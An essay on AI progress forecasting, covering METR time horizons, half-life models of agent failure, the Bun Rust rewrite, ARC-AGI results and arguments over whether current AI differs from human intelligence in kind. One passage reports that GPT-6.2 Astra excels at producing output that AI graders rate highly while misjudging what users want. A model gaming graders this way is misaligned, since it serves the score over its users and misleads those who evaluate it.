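Even a rapid feedback loop might never produce a single step that meets AI Impacts' ten-year standard. Anthropic's two years of progress in one year put it about a year ahead of its old trend. Patel imagines the six years of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 happening in one year. If a company released a new model every three months, each would add about a year and a half of progress at the old pace. Erdil describes the full software explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months. With a new model every month, each would add about 20 months of progress.

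The loop could also strengthen smoothly and still change the pace abruptly. In the earlier calculation, a loop at 50% of the threshold strength makes algorithms improve twice as fast in the long run, a loop at 80% five times as fast, and a loop at 90% ten times as fast. A small rise near the threshold therefore matters far more than the same rise lower down, as it did in Fermi's reactor. People might see the change coming if they measured the strength of the loop, but they would get little warning from the pace alone.

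Whether outsiders notice the intermediate steps depends on what companies release. If a laboratory built a new model each month for six months but released only the last one, its staff would see rapid but continuous progress, while everyone else would see ten years of progress in a day.

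## Are today's systems slower and less reliable than people?

Some people think current AI systems already do the same kind of work as people, only slowly and poorly. If they are right, today's systems differ from human-level AI only in degree, and more compute and better training should close the gap. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this view in their study of time horizons. Horizons seem to have grown mainly because models became more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, which are abilities people also have.

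Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helps separate slow thinking from poor thinking. According to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, he used "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The distinction also applies to systems below human level. A system that was merely slow would catch up with people if it had faster chips or more time, but one that reasons badly might still answer badly with the extra time.

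### Time and cost on the same task

The best-documented large comparison from 2026 is the rewrite of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would need a full year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of Claude did it in 11 days for roughly $165,000.

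Sumner didn't say how big the team would be, so the table assumes three engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year and cost $100 an hour. It also assumes that every copy of Claude ran day and night.

| | Claude | Three engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 11 days | 1 year |
| Hours of work | 16,900 | 6,000 |
| Cost | $165,000 | $600,000 |

Claude finished about 33 times sooner and cost much less, but it may have used almost three times as many hours of work. Most of the speed came from running many copies at once without breaks. Single agents are also usually faster than people on smaller tasks. METR says they are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. That comparison leaves out the time agents spend on tasks they fail.

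The new Bun evidently works. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used it since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. But Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the estimate of a year comes from someone with an interest in the comparison. The cost also leaves out his own time. In a passage Willison quotes, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days reading the output for problems and getting Claude to change its procedure.

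This job suited AI unusually well because the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and a test suite with a million checks could find mistakes automatically.

Machines can also be more efficient than people in unfamiliar settings. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people, according to Live Science. It did so with supporting software that rival developers can't use, and its score fell from 99.9% to 62.7% with the standard software. Taking fewer actions doesn't necessarily save time or money.

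An older example shows that a machine's success can be expensive. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a puzzle on which OpenAI had tested a preview of its o3 model. The model used a great deal of computing power to solve it, but Ord said his ten-year-old could solve it too, and he thought someone online would do it for less than $5.

Work that current models do well but more slowly than people is harder to find. On the tasks where they lag furthest behind people, they usually fail. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Faster chips wouldn't help much with either task, so "slow" no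 longer describes these systems' problems well.

### A constant chance of failure

"Poor" has more evidence behind it, and the simplest account of it comes from Ord. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its chance of success is then

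success = 2^(−T/h)

T is the length of the task, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. We would expect this if a long task were a chain of small steps that all had to go right, and the agent rarely recovered from an error.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting success to 0.8 gives T = 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

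Failures make long tasks expensive, even if each attempt is cheap. Suppose an attempt costs 2% of what a person would charge for the same task, and checking whether it succeeded costs nothing. The agent's chance of success halves with each half-life of task length, so a task ten half-lives long takes 1,024 attempts on average, which cost about 20 times as much as the person. The agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than about 5.6 half-lives. Halving the price of an attempt raises that limit by just one half-life, while doubling the half-life doubles the limit.

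The half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Under the model, that implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The table compares the half-life model with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through both measurements.

| Length of task | Success, half-life model | Success, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
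| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 seems to do worse than the half-life model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. Its 50% horizon of nearly five hours is therefore misleading for someone who wants to delegate a half-hour task and have it done properly.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

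Perhaps agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a formula that allows for this, in which success is 2^(−(T/h)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model he tested. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant rate. A k of 0.6, which he considers typical of AI agents, would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. That still isn't short enough, and Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5's own k was no lower than other models'.

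But a failure rate can appear to fall when it doesn't. An agent could almost always succeed on half of all tasks, whatever their length, and have a half-life of 37 minutes on the rest. It would then complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, as Opus 4.5 does. Its chance of failure would stay constant during each task, but the rate would appear to fall because the long tasks it completed would be the ones that suit it.

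Real agents show some of this pattern. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) used a statistical model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It estimated that a leading AI model, probably Opus 4.5, had an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about five minutes for a task picked at random. The first figure is fairly close to Ord's prediction. METR's staff estimated 42 minutes for the same AI model on their newer set of tasks, and they doubted that the true figure was as low as five.

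Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like the one for Opus 4.5 can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Running the same task repeatedly can help. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, succeeding twice is harder than succeeding once at the longer task, because each run has to get through the risky opening again. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear signs of a falling rate for any model. The older data suggested a rising rate for the five leading models. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as the assumption that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length.

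A more direct test is to lengthen the same task and see how success changes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this for 36 combinations of model and task. A constant chance of failure at each step best described the results in 28 of them. In the other eight, success fell more abruptly, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some length and then failing. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that Ord's original idea may be roughly right for a single kind of task, even if it fails for a mixture.

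Measurement error also explains some of the shortfall. METR (2026) examined this for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons were almost 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. Correcting for noise in the human times reduced the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 76 minutes. Ord's half-life model would then predict an 80% horizon of 147 minutes, so the correction removes much of the gap, but the prediction is still about twice the corrected figure. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27.

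Varied difficulty and noise could therefore together explain the shortfall without any change in how agents fail during a task, but nobody has shown how much each contributes. The uncertainty is greater at higher required success rates. Ord notes that Hamilton's formula and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet the formula gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

People are not very reliable on METR's tasks either. Ord observed that the people METR timed succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which is a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5's. But their success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer, and they still completed more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed less than 1%. This may mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes, or only that METR combined results from people of different skill levels. METR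 also says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, so it would be wrong to conclude that Opus 4.5 was more reliable than a professional doing familiar work.

### Research that nobody can check automatically

Open-ended research has no answer that a computer can mark, unlike the tasks METR used to measure Opus 4.5. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and access to specialised chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

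They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre", and the other complained that the agent had tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method could work.

The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents weren't slow either, since the original authors had spent months on the same questions.

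The agents weren't short of resources either. One used just over a third of its credit and the other about 40%. The first had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying something different, and a 24-hour extension didn't fix either paper.

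The agents misjudged what would count as a good answer, and they would probably have kept misjudging it with a larger budget. The half-life model doesn't describe this kind of failure well, because no single mistake ruined the work.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. But in a second test, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the questions with different supporting software and made nearly all the same mistakes. The agents' AI reviewers also noticed many of the faults that the human experts found. If such reviewers are reliable, developers could use them to train better research agents. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether they are, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

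The contrast with Bun shows why checking matters. If an agent succeeds half the time and a test can identify the successes, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, so cheap, fast attempts can make up for poor reliability. Nobody had such a test for the research questions. Retrying also doesn't help with tasks that an agent always fails. Unlimited attempts would have raised GPT-5's success rate on tasks of around two hours from about half to only two-thirds.

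### What the difference-of-degree view predicts

If the gap is a matter of degree, 80% horizons should keep growing about as fast as 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the two had grown at similar rates, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about 3.4 doublings behind its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, the best models should reach an 80% horizon of that length about 14 months after Opus 4.5, in early 2027.

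Today's systems may be close to matching people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is the same as for Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be about 3 hours 45 minutes. Both assumptions are shaky, and the report is second-hand.

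Slow improvement in a model's basic error wouldn't count against the view, because small improvements in predicting text have evidently gone along with large improvements in finishing tasks. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times more compute, while the curves from Gundlach and colleagues imply about 1,700 times for the part that a model can remove. Even with effective compute growing tenfold a year, halving it would take between three and six years. But the half-life doubles every four months, so the failure rate per minute halves every four months.

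A lasting split, in which 50% horizons kept growing while 80% horizons stalled, would be harder to explain. It would mean that models were learning to do harder tasks without becoming reliable at easier ones. Naam argues that something similar is happening outside the benchmarks, because the 80% horizon for research tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

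Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers. If the agents need only more of what they already have, their scores should rise, perhaps to "weak reject" before "accept". That view would be hard to maintain if the agents' engineering became nearly perfect over several generations while their scores stayed at 1 and 2.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be an early warning of such a split. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but is very bad at working out what its user wants, a fault he thought models no longer had. If judgement improved along with problem-solving, a stronger model shouldn't have worse judgement. But this is one blogger's summary of users' reactions to one release. He also reports that the model is very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly, so the fault may come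 from how OpenAI trained it. Similar complaints about the next models from several developers would be much stronger evidence of a split.

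## Do today's systems differ from human intelligence in kind?

A lasting split between problem-solving and judgement would surprise people who think today's systems are just slow and unreliable. Other researchers already believe that people have some ability that current AI doesn't have even in a weak form, and that more compute won't supply it as long as developers keep using present methods. The claim about compute matters more for forecasting, because a system could lack an ability today and gain it from the next tenfold increase in training compute.

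Claims about "present methods" need a date, because the meaning of the term changes. In 2023 it mostly meant training larger and larger networks to predict text. By 2025 it also covered reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. Someone who said in 2023 that predicting text would never produce good reasoning may have been right, but later systems aren't evidence either way, because developers changed the method.

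AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) shows how such claims can become outdated. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, said that nobody knew how to give computers common sense or how to represent the meaning of language and images. He didn't think deep learning was likely to solve these problems without a major change of direction. He said he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. Language models now answer questions about stories easily, and developers achieved this by scaling up deep learning. Davis could still say that the models lack common sense in some deeper way, but he would need a new test to show it.

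### Learning from little data

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, calculates how much a child could hear at 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. Its author calls this estimate ludicrously high and thinks the true figure is probably at least 10 to 100 times lower.

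| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Child by age four, likely | 1–10 million |
| Child by age four, upper limit | 105 million |
| Person by adulthood | 200 million |
| Leading language model | Tens to hundreds of trillions |

A model trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) has processed 50,000 times as much language as an adult, and one trained on 100 trillion has processed 500,000 times as much.

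Evolution might explain part of the gap, since a baby's brain starts with a useful structure. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store 10 trillion tokens of text, which take up tens of thousands of gigabytes. The genome could encode a very good method of learning, which people who believe in a difference of kind think AI lacks.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the gap is smaller than it looks, partly because learners can go over the same data several times, as people do when they replay memories. A commenter objected that someone replaying a memory isn't paying attention to what is in front of them, so the replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

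Making models bigger doesn't help much. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked out how to divide compute between model size and data, fitted this formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides compute optimally, the term for model size is about 82% as large as the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the size term. The data term could then grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss, so the developer could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which would shrink a 50,000-fold gap only to about 6,000-fold.

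Loss may be the wrong measure, though. People are poor at guessing the next word of a random web page, so they don't belong on this curve. The inefficiency is also mainly in training, since a trained model can often learn a new rule from a few examples in its instructions.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. If a developer rewards only the final result, each attempt provides at most one bit of information, because it either succeeded or failed. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. A person who fails at a long task usually learns more than the fact that they failed, because they can often tell which step went wrong.

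This difference has the strongest quantitative evidence of any proposed between people and current AI. But it concerns how they learn, and a model that learned mathematics very inefficiently can still be good at mathematics. Developers can generate almost unlimited practice problems for mathematics and programming, so the inefficiency matters more for tasks with few examples, such as running one particular company.

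### Learning that lasts

A language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training. The model can use what it reads during a conversation, but it keeps none of that afterwards unless other software saves a record. The missing ability to keep learning while in use is called continual learning.

Patel became convinced of the importance of learning from practice by trying to use language models for his podcast. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, which he found impressive, but they didn't improve with practice as a human assistant would. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing notes for the next beginner, who couldn't learn to play from them however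 good they were.

Developers could keep training a model on each user's corrections, but adjusting a network's numbers for a new task can overwrite what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training also needs a great deal of data, and one user's corrections provide very little.

Sutton goes further than Patel, arguing in a 2025 interview with him that language models learn to imitate what people would say, whereas animals learn by acting and seeing what happens. He thought a system that learned from its own experience throughout its life would make the current approach obsolete. Reinforcement learning partly meets this objection, because a model being trained to prove theorems learns from whether its attempts succeed, but this kind of learning stops when training ends.

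Patel also sees evidence in how AI companies spend their money. In a December 2025 essay, reposted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Grilo, 2026), he points out that companies were building many separate skills into their models. He argues that this would be a waste if they were close to a system that learned like a person, because the system could pick up those skills on the job. A company might still do it to earn money in the meantime, so the argument is suggestive at best.

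Written notes can do more than the saxophone example implies. An agent can save a summary of what it has learned and reread it the next day, as people do with notebooks. Notes work best for facts and plans that the agent can put into words and less well for skills that are hard to describe, which may be why Patel's editing tools disappointed him.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of the system's own actions. He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching objects fall, roll and break. He proposes training networks on video to predict a simplified description of what comes next, because predicting every pixel would waste effort on details nobody can foresee, such as the movement of each leaf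 on a tree.

LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry around two million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as 30 trillion tokens of text. If he is right to count it this way, children learn from as much data as a language model does, and their data is richer. This weakens the argument that language models are less data-efficient than people, so critics of the models can't easily rely fully on both that argument and LeCun's.

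But most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and a child looking at the same wall for a minute learns almost nothing new. People born blind also grow up with normal intelligence, despite missing nearly all of the data in LeCun's calculation.

Recent results with robots count against the idea that language models can't learn to act in the physical world. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Zvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots and improved even at tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained for.

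It would be odd for a general-purpose system to more than double its score in one version if the models had no grasp of physical cause and effect. But Fable 5.2 also learned from images, so its success doesn't show that text alone would have been enough. Even if LeCun is right about text, he could be wrong about where the companies' methods lead. A simulated robot is also easier to control than a real one in a kitchen. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts for Mercedes-Benz on real production lines with a 96% success rate. That is one failure in every 25 attempts, at a job where the surroundings hardly change.

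### Abstraction and the ARC puzzles

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't reliably learn abstract rules. In an early experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1. A person would have seen that the rule was "copy the number", but the network had learned something that matched this rule only for even numbers. Marcus wants developers to combine networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to any input.

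The AI researcher François Chollet built ARC-AGI, a test of this kind of weakness, in 2019. Each puzzle shows pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, perhaps by moving objects as if gravity were pulling them or by deleting all but the largest shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) notes that each puzzle usually has two to six examples and that the rule changes every time, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

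ARC Prize (2025), the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, said the puzzles reveal gaps that scaling up models alone does not close. According to Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet had said more bluntly that large language models were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years.

For a while the results supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although training compute had grown around 70-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Then a preview of o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason in steps, scored 76% in December 2024. ARC Prize responded with harder versions of the test.

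| Test | Released | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (2020) | 76% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% (May 2025) | Over 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid but harder rules. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while language models without step-by-step reasoning scored 0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that refinement loops did best in the foundation's 2025 contest. In a refinement loop, a program proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and revises it. The winning entry scored 24%, and the leading companies' models had passed 90% by the following summer.

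ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* explains that the games rely only on basic ideas such as cause and effect and the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight. ARC Prize (2026) reported a best AI score of 0.26% at launch, later revised to 0.5%. Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra doubled that in September.

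High scores don't always mean general ability. Cognizant scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with a tiny network trained only on ARC puzzles. Training and testing it took a little over four hours on one chip, or at most about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. The same network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with a program that had no neural network. Combined with a neural network that had won the previous year's contest, the program scored 32% on the contest's own puzzles. This somewhat supports Marcus's case for combining neural and non-neural methods, although the leading companies' models scored much higher.

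### How a harness changes the score

To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it each screen, passes its moves to the game and controls what it can remember. The choice of harness greatly affected scores on ARC-AGI-3, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows. "Effort" is how much reasoning the user allows.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
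|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

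The ability to work out the games was therefore largely there already, but the standard harness kept interrupting it. ARC Prize still considers the standard score the fair way to compare developers, and believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. For a comparison with people, OpenAI's settings seem fairer, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Scores from the two setups aren't comparable, though many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure came from the standard harness.

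Some harnesses add more than memory. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize let a small open model write and run code as it played (ARC Prize, 2026), so the score measures the model and its tools together.

The human score of "100%" means that every game is one people can solve. The official measure also rewards players for using few moves, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on that measure in the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but it based the estimate on the official records of play.

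With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the games' levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after AI learned to finish the games. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. This looks a lot like the abstraction that Marcus and Chollet said was missing, and even like a simple world model. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

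### An uneven profile

Karpathy popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for models that could solve hard mathematical problems but might say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A person who is expert at something difficult is usually competent at its easier parts, so we tend to expect the same from a machine. Karpathy said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away, though he called the remaining problems tractable. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the same podcast a month later that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental.

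*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, shows the profile most clearly. It scores two models on several abilities, each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
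| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas, and two years later GPT-5 scored above zero in three of them. Developers had used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to reason, and they let it take in sound and images, while the first public version of GPT-4 took only text. These changes probably mattered more than extra compute. GPT-5 still scored zero on memory storage because, like GPT-4, it stops learning when its training ends.

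Newer models are still uneven. Patel complains that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom Zvi quotes, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". In November 2026 Google launched a test of 544 elementary everyday questions, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test, described in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, checks whether a model gets them right every time. Google says leading models improved significantly on it over six months.

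An uneven profile doesn't by itself mean that an ability is missing, because people would look uneven too if someone tested them on tasks machines excel at, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers. It is evidence of a difference in kind only if some of its low points stay low while everything else improves.

### Missing or only weak?

A score of zero doesn't prove that an ability is missing. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing every time. Researchers can learn more by giving easier versions of the task to models trained in the same way with 1, 10 and 100 times as much compute. If even the largest model does no better than the smallest on the easiest version, the ability is probably missing, whereas a gradual rise in scores with compute means it is present but weak.

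Without saved notes, a model whose weights never change will remember nothing from last week, however large it is, so it lacks continual learning entirely. It is less clear whether the whole system, including the software that saves its notes, lacks it too. Data efficiency improves with scale, but so slowly that matching people seems to require a new method. Robot control and the later ARC puzzles look more like weak abilities than missing ones, since general-purpose models improved at them quickly without any single famous invention.

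The first ARC test falls somewhere in between. Scores barely moved while developers scaled up text prediction, then rose sharply when they added training in reasoning. Chollet was right that scaling alone was a poor way to solve his puzzles. But the new training was added to large language models, so he was wrong to call them a dead end, at least for this purpose.

A gap may also have moved to the next test instead of closing. Models took about five years to score well on ARC-AGI-1, 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Models may be getting more general, or developers may be preparing for these tests now that they are famous. A fair series of tests would stay equally difficult for people. If the best models keep failing new tasks that most people find easy, something is probably still missing, but if test designers have to make the tasks hard for people too, the gap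 is closing. Google is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The number of good entries would be a useful measure if Google repeated the competition every year.

### What a missing ability would mean for gradual progress

Weak abilities fit the view that progress is gradual, because forecasters can measure them early and extend the trend, which they can't do for abilities that still score zero. If human-level AI needs a new way of learning, someone might find it next year or in 30 years, and the scores of current models would be little help in predicting when.

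Its arrival could also have large effects, because so much compute and data already exist, a kind of hardware overhang. A model that learned as much from each word as people do would have at least 50,000 lifetimes' worth of text to learn from. If 100,000 copies of a continual learner each spent a year in a different job and then pooled what they had learned, every copy would have 100,000 years of experience. Much of the text and experience would overlap, so the gain would be smaller than these totals.

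In his 2025 essay, Patel nevertheless expects plenty of warning. Like Christiano, he expects weaker versions to come first, so the public should see a poor form of continual learning before a good one. The history of reasoning training offers some support for this. It produced what looked like a leap on ARC-AGI-1, but scores on the broad Epoch Capabilities Index grew faster without a single huge jump.

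AI systems might also find the missing method for learning well themselves, as Patel assumes in forecasting superintelligence by 2030. Systems that learn badly could still do this if they were good at AI research, since evolution produced an efficient learner without being one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a lack of data would slow such an explosion but not stop it. In that case, an ability could stay at zero through years of otherwise smooth progress, then improve very quickly once AI systems were good enough at research to find what people had missed.
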